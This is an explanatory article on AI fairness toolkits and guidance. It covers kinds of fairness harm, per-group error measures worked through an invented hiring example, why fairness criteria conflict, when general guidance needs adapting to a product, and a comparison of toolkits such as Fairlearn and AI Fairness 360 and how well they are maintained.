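# Fairness toolkits and guidance for AI practitioners, and how to fit them to a particular product

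## What fairness resources do, and the measures they use

A fairness resource is a software toolkit, checklist, playbook or written guide meant to help practitioners find and reduce ways an AI system treats some groups of people worse than others. "Practitioner" here means anyone who helps design, build, test, buy or run such a system, including product managers and policy staff as well as engineers. Microsoft, Google and IBM have all published toolkits and guidelines of this kind (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022, *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*). Universities, city governments and volunteer projects have also published their own. Most of these resources are meant to suit many products, sectors and settings.

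### Fairness-related harms

*Fairlearn* (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, 2023), a paper on the open-source toolkit of that name, defines "fairness-related harm" as a negative impact on a group of people, such as people of a particular race, gender, age or disability status. The definition does not depend on cause or intent because, according to the project's user guide, *Fairness in Machine Learning*, social prejudice in the training data, too few examples of some group and flaws in the system itself are hard to tell apart and often make one another worse. A team can therefore cause such a harm even if no one on it is prejudiced.

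An allocation harm occurs when a system unfairly gives or withholds opportunities, resources or information. Weerts and colleagues cite software that was less likely to recommend Black patients for a programme of extra medical care than white patients of similar health. Allocation harms can also occur in hiring, lending and school admissions.

Quality-of-service harms occur when a system works less well for some people than for others, even if it isn't allocating anything. For example, image-recognition software may make more errors on photographs of darker-skinned women than of lighter-skinned men. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) lists the effects on the people harmed: annoyance at a product that does not recognise who they are, extra effort to get the result that others get at once, or loss of the product's benefit altogether.

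Stereotyping is a harm of representation, which means the harm is in how a system depicts people. Abbasi (2019), in *Fairness in representation*, describes it as assigning characteristics shared by only a few members of a group to all of them. The Fairlearn guide gives the example of a search engine that completes a half-typed query about a group with a stereotype, and adds that flattering stereotypes do harm too. Abbasi also shows how stereotyping in the data can later lead to a different kind of harm, unfair allocation.

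Toolkits cover some of these harms better than others. Fairlearn's maintainers say their package is most applicable to allocation and quality-of-service harms because those are the easiest to measure. If such a package finds no problems, that is not evidence that a product is free of stereotyping.

### What each kind of resource gives its user

A fairness toolkit is software that, in the simplest case, takes three columns of data: what was true of each person, what the model predicted, and which group the person belongs to. Fairlearn, one such library, then computes the chosen measure for each group and the differences or ratios between groups. Toolkits usually also include mitigation algorithms, which are designed to shrink the gaps. Some alter the data before training, for instance by removing the correlation between the input features and group membership. Others constrain the training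 so that the model becomes as accurate as it can while the gap in some error rate stays under a limit. Others leave the trained model unchanged and set a different cut-off score for each group.

A checklist gives a team questions to answer and a written record of its answers. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) reproduces part of an impact-assessment form that works this way. For the goal of equal quality of service, the team lists the stakeholders the system will affect and the demographic groups the team is prioritizing, then describes how the system might affect each group. If the goal does not apply, the team enters "N/A". The form involves no calculation, so a team can complete it before a model exists. The quality of the answers depends on what the team already knows about its users.

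Playbooks are longer and more explanatory. They list harms by name and subtype, with advice on what to do about them. Sector guidance restates the general ideas for one field. Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), for example, focuses on how AI systems affect citizens, and is meant to help readers choose a definition of fairness, find common biases and reduce them. In finance, *Measuring Fairness in Financial Transaction Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes allocation harm in terms of card marketing, in which a bank might recommend a worse card to one group or never send that group a promotion. The general lists include the same kind of harm, but a product team at a card company would recognise it sooner from this description.

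### Measuring groups separately

The toolkits' calculations all start with disaggregated evaluation, measuring a system's performance for each group instead of on average. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) shows why this matters. The laboratory, a British measurement institute, tested the software that UK police use to compare a photograph of an unknown person with stored custody images. With no minimum match score, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, which looks close to perfect.

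The testers then set a minimum score of 0.8 and searched for people who were not in the database, so that any match was a mistake. The software returned a false match in 0.04% of searches for White subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. Among Black subjects, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. At a stricter setting of 0.9, there were no false matches, but the software missed more of the people it should have found. It found 98% of Asian, 91% of White and 87% of Black subjects. Black subjects had the worst figures at both settings, but the operator's choice of setting affected the size of the gaps and whether White or Asian subjects had the best figures. According to the UK government's *Summary* (2025) of the test, trained staff check every match by eye, and the Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm that can run at settings with no significant demographic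 variation.

This invented example illustrates the common measures. A tool screens 100 job applicants from group A, 50 of them qualified, and 100 from group B, 20 of them qualified. It selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified applicants in each group. It therefore selects 45 people from group A (40 qualified and 5 unqualified) and 24 from group B (16 qualified and 8 unqualified).

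Each applicant falls into one of four categories. True positives (TP) are qualified and selected, false negatives (FN) are qualified and rejected, false positives (FP) are unqualified and selected, and true negatives (TN) are unqualified and rejected. The measures are ratios of the number of applicants in these categories.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (share qualified) | (TP + FN) / everyone | 50/100 = 50% | 20/100 = 20% |
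| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 45/100 = 45% | 24/100 = 24% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 5/50 = 10% | 8/80 = 10% |
| False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | 10/50 = 20% | 4/20 = 20% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 40/45 = 89% | 16/24 = 67% |

A fairness criterion requires one or more of these measures to be equal across groups. Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal selection rates. The tool fails this criterion because its selection rates are 24% and 45%, a ratio of 0.53. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb for employment, a ratio below 0.8 is treated as a sign of adverse impact. The criterion of equal error rates, called equalised odds in the research literature, requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. The tool meets it exactly. Predictive parity requires equal precision, and the tool fails this criterion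 too.

Each criterion reflects a complaint that someone could reasonably make. Qualified applicants have the same four-in-five chance of selection in either group, so they have nothing to object to. But members of group B overall are selected about half as often as members of group A, and they could object to that. On the shortlist, one in three candidates from group B is unqualified, compared with one in nine from group A, so a recruiter may start to trust the tool's choices from group B less.

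### Why the criteria conflict

A better tool generally could not satisfy everyone, because base rates differ between groups.

Take selection rates first. A group's selection rate is its base rate times the share of qualified people selected, plus the remainder of the group times the false positive rate. If both groups have the same error rates, the gap between their selection rates works out as

(base rate of A − base rate of B) × (share of qualified selected − share of unqualified selected),

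which in the example is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, the 21 points between 45% and 24%. The product is zero only if the base rates are equal or if the tool selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, in which case it is no better than a lottery. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, reach the same conclusion by a graphical route. A flawless tool does not escape either. It would select 50 people from A and 20 from B, and the ratio would fall to 0.40. The web guide *Group Fairness Metrics* states the general point: where base rates differ, a perfect classifier cannot satisfy demographic parity.

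Forcing the selection rates to match shifts the unfairness to the error rates. If the employer selects 45 applicants from each group, at least 25 of those from group B must be unqualified, because B has only 20 qualified applicants. B's false positive rate then rises to at least 31%. If the employer instead cuts group A's selections to 24, at least 26 of A's 50 qualified applicants are rejected. A's false negative rate is then at least 52%, while B's stays at 20%.

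Precision conflicts with equal error rates in a similar way. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, ties the quantities together in one equation, where p is the base rate, PPV (positive predictive value) is another name for precision, and FPR and FNR are the two error rates:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different base rates, the equation implies that their false positive rates must differ. To raise group B's precision to 89% while still selecting 16 of its qualified applicants, the tool could select only 2 unqualified applicants from B, a false positive rate of 2.5%. An unqualified applicant from A would then be four times as likely to be selected as one from B.

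Chouldechova was writing about a dispute over COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk label. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the score had equal precision for both groups. Both sides calculated correctly but applied different criteria. In the Florida data that ProPublica released, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a score with equal precision was bound to have some imbalance in error rates. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that give a probability. Unless prediction is perfect or base rates are equal, a score cannot mean the same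 thing in both groups and also give the groups equal average scores among reoffenders and among non-reoffenders. The proof holds however the scores are produced, so it applies to human judges as well as software.

The practical importance of these theorems is debatable because, in their simplest form, they concern exact equality, which few practitioners need. Bell, Bynum and Drushchak (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, show that a large set of models can satisfy several of the criteria together if the criteria are relaxed slightly. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on 18 real-world datasets that support the same conclusion. The screening example partly supports it too. If a higher cut-off for group B led the tool to select 15 qualified and 4 unqualified applicants, B's false positive rate would be 5%, its false negative rate 25% and its precision 79%, each within ten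 points of A's figure. But the selection-rate ratio would drop from 0.53 to 0.42. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that the gaps in their criteria can be very small only when the data come close to equal base rates or perfect prediction. Compromise is therefore possible, but there is less room for it as base rates diverge, and someone still has to decide whether a ten-point gap is small enough.

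Adding more criteria does not help either. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that no finite list of criteria can certify a model as fair. Each criterion compares the two groups in one respect, and if the groups' data differ at all, even with equal base rates, some further comparison will expose a difference that the list missed. The result is less alarming than it sounds, because it counts any statistical difference between groups as a possible violation, and many such differences would not concern anyone.

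The choice between selection rates and error rates depends on information outside the data, such as why only 20 people in group B count as qualified. If "qualified" records the past ratings of managers who undervalued group B, equal error rates mean only that the tool reproduces those ratings equally well in both groups, and there is more reason to look at selection rates. Error rates are more appropriate if the label is sound. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* sets out these assumptions for each measure. The usual measures can also miss a disparity. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a study by Sariola and colleagues in which resampling a hiring dataset to equalise base rates appeared to produce parity on those measures, but a check against audit-study data still showed a disparity of about 10%.

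What happens to the people a system selects also matters. A false positive in hiring gives someone an undeserved interview, whereas a false positive from COMPAS may lead to a harsher sentence for a defendant. Chouldechova mentions another risk score, used in federal supervision, where a high-risk label is meant to bring support, so the same error may help the person who receives it. A toolkit computes the false positive rate the same way in all these cases. *Getting Fairness Right* (Ruf, Boutharouite and Detyniecki, 2020) provides a flow chart for choosing among criteria, but its users must decide matters such as whether the labels are trustworthy, whether differences between groups are real or the product of past injustice, and how serious a mistake would be. Fairlearn's maintainers say there is "no mathematical approach to solve the conflict".

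Deng and colleagues say this dependence on context is one reason general-purpose toolkits are so hard to design. It also raises three questions for a practitioner with a particular product. Why tailor general guidance, given the effort it takes? What resources already exist, and which products and users did their makers intend them for? How much of a general checklist or published test result still applies to a new product?

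## Deciding whether general guidance is enough: the case for tailoring and the case against

Contextualisation means adapting a fairness resource to one product: its purpose, users, sector, law and development process. It takes time that a team could spend on other things, including other fairness work. The argument for doing it anyway has four premises:

1. The makers of any fairness resource assume things about the setting in which people will use it.
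2. Settings differ, so some of these assumptions are false for some products.
3. A team that relies on a false assumption will draw a wrong conclusion or miss a harm.
4. Adapting the resource prevents enough of these mistakes to be worth the effort.

Researchers have supported the first two premises well. They have documented some cases of the third and have hardly tested the fourth.

### The portability trap

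Critics of general-purpose toolkits often start from the "portability trap", a term from *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019). A team falls into the trap when it takes a technical solution designed for one social setting and uses it in another, where it may mislead or harm people. Selbst and colleagues trace the habit to programmers' training, which teaches them to value reusable code. Machine learning encourages it further. Predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, a borrower will default or an employee will do badly is mathematically the same task, sorting cases into two classes, so the same algorithm seems to suit all three. Many fairness researchers then treated the definition of fairness as reusable too.

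The trouble is that different methods depend on different assumptions. Some depend on the recorded data being close to the facts that matter. Others depend on the groups being broadly alike, so that any difference in the data must come from distortion. The screening example in the previous section raised the same question of whether group B's low share of qualified applicants was real or came from bad records. A team that picks a method off the shelf adopts one of these assumptions, perhaps without noticing.

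Selbst and colleagues point out that even within one sector, two courts may have such different fairness concerns that a system built for one does not suit the other. How people use a system also affects its fairness. A developer might promise that a risk score keeps racial disparity under some limit, but the promise holds only if judges follow the score. If they override it in some cases and not others, the disparity in actual decisions could be much larger.

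This argument is conceptual, so it explains how a transfer can fail but doesn't estimate how often that happens. Selbst and colleagues also overstate it somewhat when they write that a portable approach "will almost always undo the very possibility of fairness". Calculating error rates separately for each group is as informative for police face-matching software as for a hiring tool, although the meaning of a gap between groups has to be worked out again for each product.

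### The four-fifths rule outside employment

The four-fifths rule is a documented case of a measure being used too far outside its original setting. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) traces its spread from US employment regulation into general software. "Disparate impact" is the US legal term for unintentional discrimination against a protected group. A court deciding such a claim first needs a statistical comparison with a suitable reference population, and it gives more weight to significance tests than to the four-fifths rule. The employer can then defend the practice as a business necessity, and whether a less discriminatory alternative exists may also matter. Computer scientists reduced all of this to a single ratio of selection rates with a cut-off of 0.8, and called the ratio "disparate impact".

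Watkins and colleagues found that six of the seven toolkits they examined in February 2022 suggested the 80% threshold. The makers of Aequitas, an open-source auditing toolkit, applied it to other measures as well, including false positive rates. IBM's AI Fairness 360 used it in a tutorial on medical spending. Two commercial products offered it to financial firms, which are subject to different anti-discrimination rules. The exception, Fairlearn, suggested no threshold and included a warning about portability. Even so, one data scientist who found no threshold in Fairlearn took the 80% figure from AI Fairness 360 rather than using their own judgement to set one.

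The ratio can also mislead because of how it is calculated. Suppose a lender approves 98% of applicants from one group and 90% from another. The ratio of approval rates is 0.92, which passes comfortably. But the lender refuses 2% of the first group and 10% of the second, so applicants in the second group are five times as likely to be turned down. The original rule compares each group with the group that has the highest selection rate, whereas the researchers' version compares a minority with the majority. If the majority does worse, the researchers' version will not flag the disparity.

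Watkins and colleagues show that a false assumption spread widely and could lead a company to a wrong legal conclusion. They did not trace what users did with the results, so the harm to applicants or borrowers is an inference, though a reasonable one.

### What product teams said they needed

Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, asked practitioners directly. They interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at 10 major companies, then surveyed 267 practitioners to see how common the interviewees' problems were. Many of the needs depended on the product:

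- **Essay scoring.** A technical director suggested that the groups to compare might be native and non-native speakers, not only the usual ethnic and gender groups. An engineer needed high-scoring essays by African American students, which were rare in the data, and did not know which schools to collect them from.
- **School software.** US privacy law and district policies typically bar companies from collecting pupils' individual demographic data. A standard toolkit cannot run without that column.
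- **Image captioning.** One system often labelled female doctors as nurses. The team replaced both labels with "healthcare professional", a design change that no mitigation algorithm would have produced.
- **Image search.** A search for "CEO" returned mostly white men. When the team explored changing this, it learned from user studies that many people thought it unethical for the company to "manipulate" results.
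- **Chatbots.** Whether a reply does harm can depend on the whole conversation. One interviewee wanted to simulate conversations in order to find risky patterns.

Of the survey respondents asked each question, 62% said help identifying the relevant groups would be very or extremely useful, and 70% said the same of tools that work without individual demographic data.

These figures probably overstate demand across the industry. Holstein and colleagues recruited through contacts and sought out teams whose products had received bad press, so they may have reached unusually motivated people. Respondents could also call a hypothetical tool useful without committing to use it.

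The same study also gives some support to the case against tailoring. Holstein and colleagues saw "many commonalities" across companies, roles and applications, and several interviewees wanted more standard processes. One complained that developers had a checklist for accuracy but none for fairness. In the survey, 67% of those asked wanted tools for pooling knowledge with other teams. One interviewee whose team had tried this said it did not necessarily produce a list of best practices, because each problem had its own nuances. Most of these people wanted guidance for a type of product, such as a summary of fairness research on language software, which many companies could share, rather than a guide written for their product alone.

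Later research has repeated this complaint. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners, and more than 100 of them reported that guidance was too abstract to apply. For example, teams building recommender systems needed to measure how much exposure each supplier or creator gets and how current recommendations affect future data. Toolkits built for yes-or-no decisions do not cover these measurements. *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (2025) examined practitioners' own writing and found that they treat fairness as something to define for each application.

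This is a lot of agreement, but most of it comes from practitioners' own accounts. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Only nine included participants from Asia. Practitioners are a good source on what frustrates them, but they are less reliable on whether a tailored resource would have led them to build a fairer product.

### Who does the adapting

General-purpose resources usually come with advice to customise them. Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2023), in *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, examined what this leaves users to do. In mid-2021 they collected 57 candidate toolkits from recent research papers and from Google searches a practitioner might run, such as "AI fairness toolkit". They dropped 30, including ones that had nothing to do with AI, were meant for classrooms, offered only information or showed little sign of use. Technology companies had helped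 to make 16 of the remaining 27.

Most of the toolkits addressed developers, data scientists and other technical staff. Many also recommended involving a wider range of people, such as customers, advocacy groups and communities that the system might affect. But they rarely explained how to find these people, what to ask them or what influence to give them. They offered even less help to employees whose managers wanted to ship the product on time. Several toolkits encouraged team members to speak up about problems, but only one included resources to help workers organise and gain the power to do so.

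Wong and colleagues explain that toolkit makers leave out context so that a toolkit can be used in any setting, which helps it spread. Users, many of them engineers with no training in this kind of work, must then work out what the general terms mean for their product. Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, add that resources that recommend customisation often don't explain how to do it or who should. The engineers may struggle even with the technical part. According to Deng and colleagues' 2026 review, studies from 2021 to 2025 kept finding practitioners who did not understand how the standard fairness measures differ.

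Wong and colleagues read the toolkits and their documentation but did not watch anyone use them. They also chose the 27 toolkits for variety, so the counts do not describe toolkits in general. Some of the gaps they found do little to support tailoring, because a general guide could fill them. Advice on recruiting and interviewing affected people, for example, would be useful to almost any team.

### Three claims that need different evidence

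People who say that "fairness depends on context" may mean that the harms differ by product, that the right measure differs, or that the organisational process differs. A team could accept one of these claims and reject the others.

To test whether harms differ between products, researchers could give the same general list of harms to teams with different products, then compare the teams' predictions with the complaints and incidents that followed. If the list missed different things for different products, the claim that harms differ would be right. The cases in Holstein and colleagues suggest that it is partly right, because the categories of harm seem to carry over quite well between products, while the groups and the examples do not. Labelling female doctors as nurses is stereotyping, which the general lists already include, but the teams could not have learned from a general list that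 captioning needed a check on occupations and essay scoring a check on non-native speakers.

The claim about measures is partly about facts and partly about values. As the previous section explained, a false positive can do far more damage in sentencing than in hiring. Selbst and colleagues add that in a résumé screen the false negative is the more serious error, because it ends the person's application. Evidence can show what happens after each kind of error and whether the labels are trustworthy, but it cannot settle whose losses should count for more. Someone has to make that choice for each product, because no tool can generally satisfy every criterion at once. This makes the claim about measures the best supported of the three.

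This does not mean that each product needs its own measure. For yes-or-no decisions, teams choose among a handful of standard measures, and a general guide can teach them how. Finding a suitable measure is harder for search engines, chatbots and captioning tools. Several of Holstein's interviewees had searched the research literature for one and often found nothing, because much of that work was about how opportunities are allocated, while their own problems were about how a system depicts people.

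A natural test of the claim about process would be a trial in which researchers gave some teams a general checklist and similar teams a tailored one, then counted the problems each team found and fixed and the hours it spent. The existing evidence is much weaker. In Deng and colleagues' 2026 review, 19 of the 161 studies proposed resources designed for a particular application, sector or stage of development. One was an impact-assessment template that Bogucka and colleagues designed with developers and compliance specialists. It was praised for fitting both the EU's AI Act and existing ways of working. That is a reason to expect people to fill it in, but it does not show that they will catch more harms.

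A detail in Holstein's interviews complicates the usual advice to tailor by product. Of two teams working on image captioning, one treated collecting more data as a last resort because of the cost, while the other started with it. Their processes were nearly opposite, so a process guide written for "image captioning" would have suited at most one of them.

### The case for shared guidance

Shared measures let outsiders compare products. An employer or auditor comparing two hiring tools learns little if one vendor reports selection rates by sex and the other reports error rates by age. A shared measure can also help regulators, even one as crude as the four-fifths rule. Watkins and colleagues note that regulators with limited resources use it outside court. The rule is a poor basis for a final judgment, but it lets a small agency check many employers and choose a few to investigate properly.

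Small companies lack the resources to write their own guidance. The studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed describe startups that recognise the need for bias testing but are too busy trying to stay in business to do it. Some larger teams in Holstein's interviews had tried to audit their products with regional or organisation-level demographic data, but all of them soon gave up for lack of time. General training is also enough to correct the most basic mistakes, without a sector-specific course. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), an interview study, found that practitioners define fairness inconsistently, and it recommends training that covers common misunderstandings such as confusing fairness with accuracy.

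The most serious objection to tailoring is that a company free to choose its own test can choose one it will pass. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) compares this to p-hacking, in which a scientist keeps reanalysing data until a result looks significant. It demonstrates two versions on real datasets. In one, the analyst keeps the same fairness measure but adds or removes protected attributes. Leaving sex out of the police face-matching test, for instance, would hide how much higher the false match rate was for Black women than for Black men. In the other, the analyst keeps the same groups but searches for a measure that the system satisfies. The vendor of the screening tool in the previous section could advertise the tool's equal error rates and not mention its unequal selection rates.

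Teams using a general toolkit may still be tempted to choose their measures after seeing the results, because the toolkit offers many to choose from. Deng and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Balayn and colleagues in which many practitioners ran every measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they picked to justify the model. A team can avoid this by writing down its groups, measure and reasons before it runs the test. According to *Fairness Hacking*, the remedies for p-hacking also work for the manipulation of groups, but remedies for selectively choosing measures are still at an early stage. It is safer to report a fixed set of measures that everyone else also reports, and to add product-specific tests without replacing any of the standard measures.

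Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, propose a different division of labour for AI systems whose providers cannot know every use in advance. They think it is impossible to prescribe fair outcomes for such systems but possible to prescribe a process. Because researchers still know little about how a provider's choices affect fairness downstream, the proposed process relies on deployers, the organisations that put a system into use. Deployers would disclose information about users and personalisation and evaluate fairness at several levels, so that someone could later act on the results for the particular use. This seems right, but somebody still has to act on the results, and a company can follow a process without changing anything. Deng and colleagues call this "symbolic compliance" and see early signs of it in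 the industry.

### When general guidance is enough

A team can probably use a general resource as it stands if it can answer yes to all of these questions:

1. Does the product produce the kind of output that the resource covers, such as a yes-or-no decision about a person?
2. Does the team know which groups are at risk, and does it have data on them?
3. Does the team know what happens to people after each kind of error, and does the recommended measure count the error that hurts them most?
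4. Has someone who knows the sector's law checked any threshold or legal term in the resource?
5. Does someone have the time and authority to act on a bad result?

A "no" shows which part of the guidance to adapt, and the rest can usually stay as it is. A US employer with a résumé screen and good records of applicants' race and sex might answer yes to everything, although passing the four-fifths rule would not settle a legal claim. The makers of a school essay scorer would answer no to the second question, since they may lack data on individual pupils and may not have considered non-native speakers. They would need to work on the groups and the data before running any toolkit, but they could keep the general list of harms. Rewriting the guidance will not help a team that answers no to the fifth question, because that team has no power to act on it.

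The stakes matter as well. If errors are minor and easy to reverse, a general checklist may catch most of the problems that matter, and the team could spend the hours saved on a riskier product. If an error could cost someone a job, a loan or their liberty, the team should treat any answer it is unsure of as a "no".

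## Choosing among toolkits, checklists and sector guidance

A team looking for help with fairness at the end of 2026 can choose from dozens of free resources, many of which do much the same thing. Mim, Zohra and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects*, catalogued 62 projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Of these, 52 handle classification, in which a model sorts cases into categories, and 34 handle regression, in which it predicts a number. Only 10 support language models or other language software. Thirty of the projects only detect unfairness, while the other 32 include methods for reducing it.

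Most of these projects name no field of application, including 82% of those that analyse data or models and 66% of those that offer guidance, such as ethics checklists. The researchers searched only public GitHub projects and kept the top ten results for each search term, so they missed guidance that regulators and companies publish as documents.

Practitioners had trouble choosing even when there were fewer tools. In *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, Lee and Singh (2021) compared six prominent toolkits and used a focus group, interviews and a survey to ask practitioners what they needed. They found gaps between what the toolkits offered and what practitioners needed. Mim and colleagues cite Lee and Singh's work as evidence that many practitioners don't know which tools exist and may lack the expertise to use them.

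### Six established toolkits

AI Fairness 360, which IBM released in 2018, offers the widest choice. It has about 70 fairness measures, and the README on GitHub's *AI Fairness 360* page lists 15 methods for reducing unfairness. According to the README, it "may be confusing" to work out which measures and methods suit a use case, so it links to guidance. The toolkit suits a researcher comparing many methods better than a product team that needs a few numbers quickly.

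The toolkit is also ageing. Its latest release, 0.6.1, dates from April 2024, according to piwheels' *aif360* page, and was still the newest on the *aif360* page of PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, in October 2026. The README lists supported Python versions only up to 3.11. According to the README, the toolkit also needs specific versions of other packages, which may conflict with a team's existing software, and installing it in a separate environment is recommended.

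Fairlearn, the package Weerts and colleagues described, offers fewer options and has the most recent release of the six. Version 0.14.0 came out in June 2026, and Fairlearn's *Installation and version guide* shows 0.15.0 in development. The user guide covers custom measures, intersecting groups (such as Black women, rather than Black people and women separately) and confidence intervals, which matter when groups are small. In the earlier screening example, group B had only 20 qualified applicants, so the 95% interval around its false negative rate of 20% runs from about 8% to 42%.

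The auditing toolkit Aequitas needs only a table of outcomes, scores and groups, according to the README on GitHub's *aequitas* page. The user then picks the measures to plot, and the project offers a decision tree to help. Version 1.0.0, which Safety CLI's *Aequitas* page dates to January 2024, added mitigation methods, including some from Fairlearn. The toolkit covers only yes-or-no classification, so it would not suit a model that predicts a hospital patient's length of stay.

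Google's What-If Tool is an interactive display that lets a user change one person's details, such as income or age, and see whether the prediction changes. This helps with questions about individual cases, which a table of group rates can't answer. The project's site, *What-If Tool*, lists support for tables, images and text, and for any model that a programmer can wrap in a Python function. But RepositoryStats' *PAIR-code/what-if-tool* page dates the latest version, 1.8.1, to October 2021, and PyPI's *witwidget* page still listed no newer one in November 2026. A team should try the tool with its current software before planning work around it.

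Two toolkits are designed for very large datasets. One is Fairness Indicators, which Google built for products with billions of users. According to TensorFlow's *Fairness Indicators* guide, the library computes common fairness measures for classifiers with two or more categories and is still in beta. It is most convenient for teams that already use TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. piwheels' *tensorflow-model-analysis* page dates the latest release of the underlying library to June 2025.

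The other, the LinkedIn Fairness Toolkit (LiFT), runs on Spark, a system for spreading calculations over many computers. LinkedIn says it can measure bias in training data and test whether performance differences between groups are statistically significant. It can also adjust the scores behind a ranked list so that qualified people in different groups have more equal chances of ranking well. This is relevant to products such as candidate search, where a person ranked 80th is effectively rejected. The code may need work, since Ecosyste.ms' *linkedin/LiFT* page, last updated in 2024, recorded no change after May 2023.

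### Newer tools for language models

These six toolkits were designed mainly for models that output a category or a score. A chatbot outputs text, so a team must decide how to score that text before it can compare groups.

Some newer tools include such scores. Oracle's *Release Notes* for its Guardian AI package describe a feature added in March 2025 that checks whether a language model produces more toxic text about one group than another. The package's mitigation method for ordinary classifiers is designed to avoid "levelling down", which means closing a gap by making a group worse off. In the screening example, the employer would have levelled down by cutting group A's selections to match group B's.

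FairLMs, another Python package, collects bias measures from research on language models. According to its PyPI page, its developers want users to be able to import and run a measure without knowing how the code works. They call a stable interface a long-term goal, so a team that builds on the package now should expect changes. LangFair instead tests a model on prompts from the team's own use case.

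Developers' attention has shifted towards tools of this kind. Mim, Vares and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?*, found that activity around LangTest, a testing library for language models, surged between 2023 and 2024. Giskard, which also gained users quickly in recent years, had more GitHub stars than any other fairness project they examined. Stars work like bookmarks, so they measure interest, not whether a tool finds harms.

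This table compares the toolkits with two resources that consist mainly of questions: Deon, an ethics checklist for data projects, and Veritas, a method for financial firms.

| Resource | What the user supplies | What the user gets | Systems covered | Latest known release or activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Fairness 360 | Outcomes, predictions, groups; training data for some methods | About 70 measures, 15 mitigation methods | Mainly classification | Release April 2024; code change November 2025 |
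| Fairlearn | Outcomes, predictions, groups | Measures by group, confidence intervals, mitigation | Classification and regression | Release June 2026 |
| Aequitas | Outcomes, scores, groups | Error and selection rates by group, plots, mitigation | Yes-or-no classification | Release January 2024 |
| What-If Tool | A working model and example cases | Interactive charts; effect of changing a case | Classification and regression on tables, images or text | Release October 2021; code change September 2024 |
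| Fairness Indicators | Outcomes, predictions, groups | Measures by group | Classification on very large datasets | Underlying library June 2025 |
| LiFT | Outcomes, predictions, groups | Measures, significance tests, adjusted rankings | Large systems, including rankings | Code change May 2023 |
| Guardian AI | A dataset, a classifier or a language model's text | Measures, including gaps in toxicity; mitigation | Classifiers and language models | Release March 2025 |
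| FairLMs | A language model or its output | Bias measures from research | Language models | Interface not yet stable |
| Deon | The team's answers | A checklist stored with the project | Any data project | Active in a 2025 study |
| Veritas | Information on purpose, data, model and monitoring | A written assessment with measurements | Financial services | Methodology 2022 |

### Which projects stay maintained

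The dates in the table are typical of the field. Mim and colleagues examined whether about 60 open-source fairness tools were still maintained (they give the total as 50, 61 and 62 in different places). They classified 32.2% as active, 62.7% as inactive and 5.1% as archived, meaning the owner has frozen the code. They also found that 53% became inactive within three years.

The researchers classified the projects using a model trained on 1,003 other GitHub projects that earlier researchers had labelled. A project counted as active if someone had changed its code in the previous six months. On average, active projects had about 14 more contributors than inactive ones, and their maintainers had accepted about 195 more proposed changes. Projects backed by companies or other non-academic organisations were the steadiest. Developers of active projects often averaged under 50 days to resolve a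 reported problem, while those of one inactive project averaged 1,131.

More contributors may keep a project alive, but a healthy project also attracts contributors, so these figures don't show which comes first. The definition of "active" is also generous. Good First Issue's *Trusted-AI/AIF360* page records a code change in November 2025, so AI Fairness 360 would have counted as active that month, although its users had received no new release for a year and a half.

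Download counts are a poor guide to whether a toolkit is being maintained. Ecosyste.ms' *aif360* page recorded more than 21,000 downloads of AI Fairness 360 in one month, but only two code changes in a year. People may keep installing a package because a tutorial recommends it or because older software depends on it.

How much maintenance matters depends on what the team wants from the toolkit. The formula for a false positive rate doesn't go out of date, and a programmer can calculate one in a few lines without any toolkit. An old package is therefore tolerable for a one-off audit if it still runs and its results match a hand calculation. Mitigation during training is riskier because the toolkit's code has to work with the team's modelling software every time the team trains the model. An unmaintained package can force the team to choose between updating its other software and keeping its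 fairness method.

### Tools for people who don't write code

Toolkits are of limited use to a product manager deciding whether to build a system at all. In *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) reviewed 226 tools for responsible AI, which includes fairness, transparency, safety and other matters. They recorded whom each tool was for, which stages of a system's life it addressed, and whether its makers reported testing its usability or effectiveness. Makers reported such testing for only 82 of the tools (36.3%).

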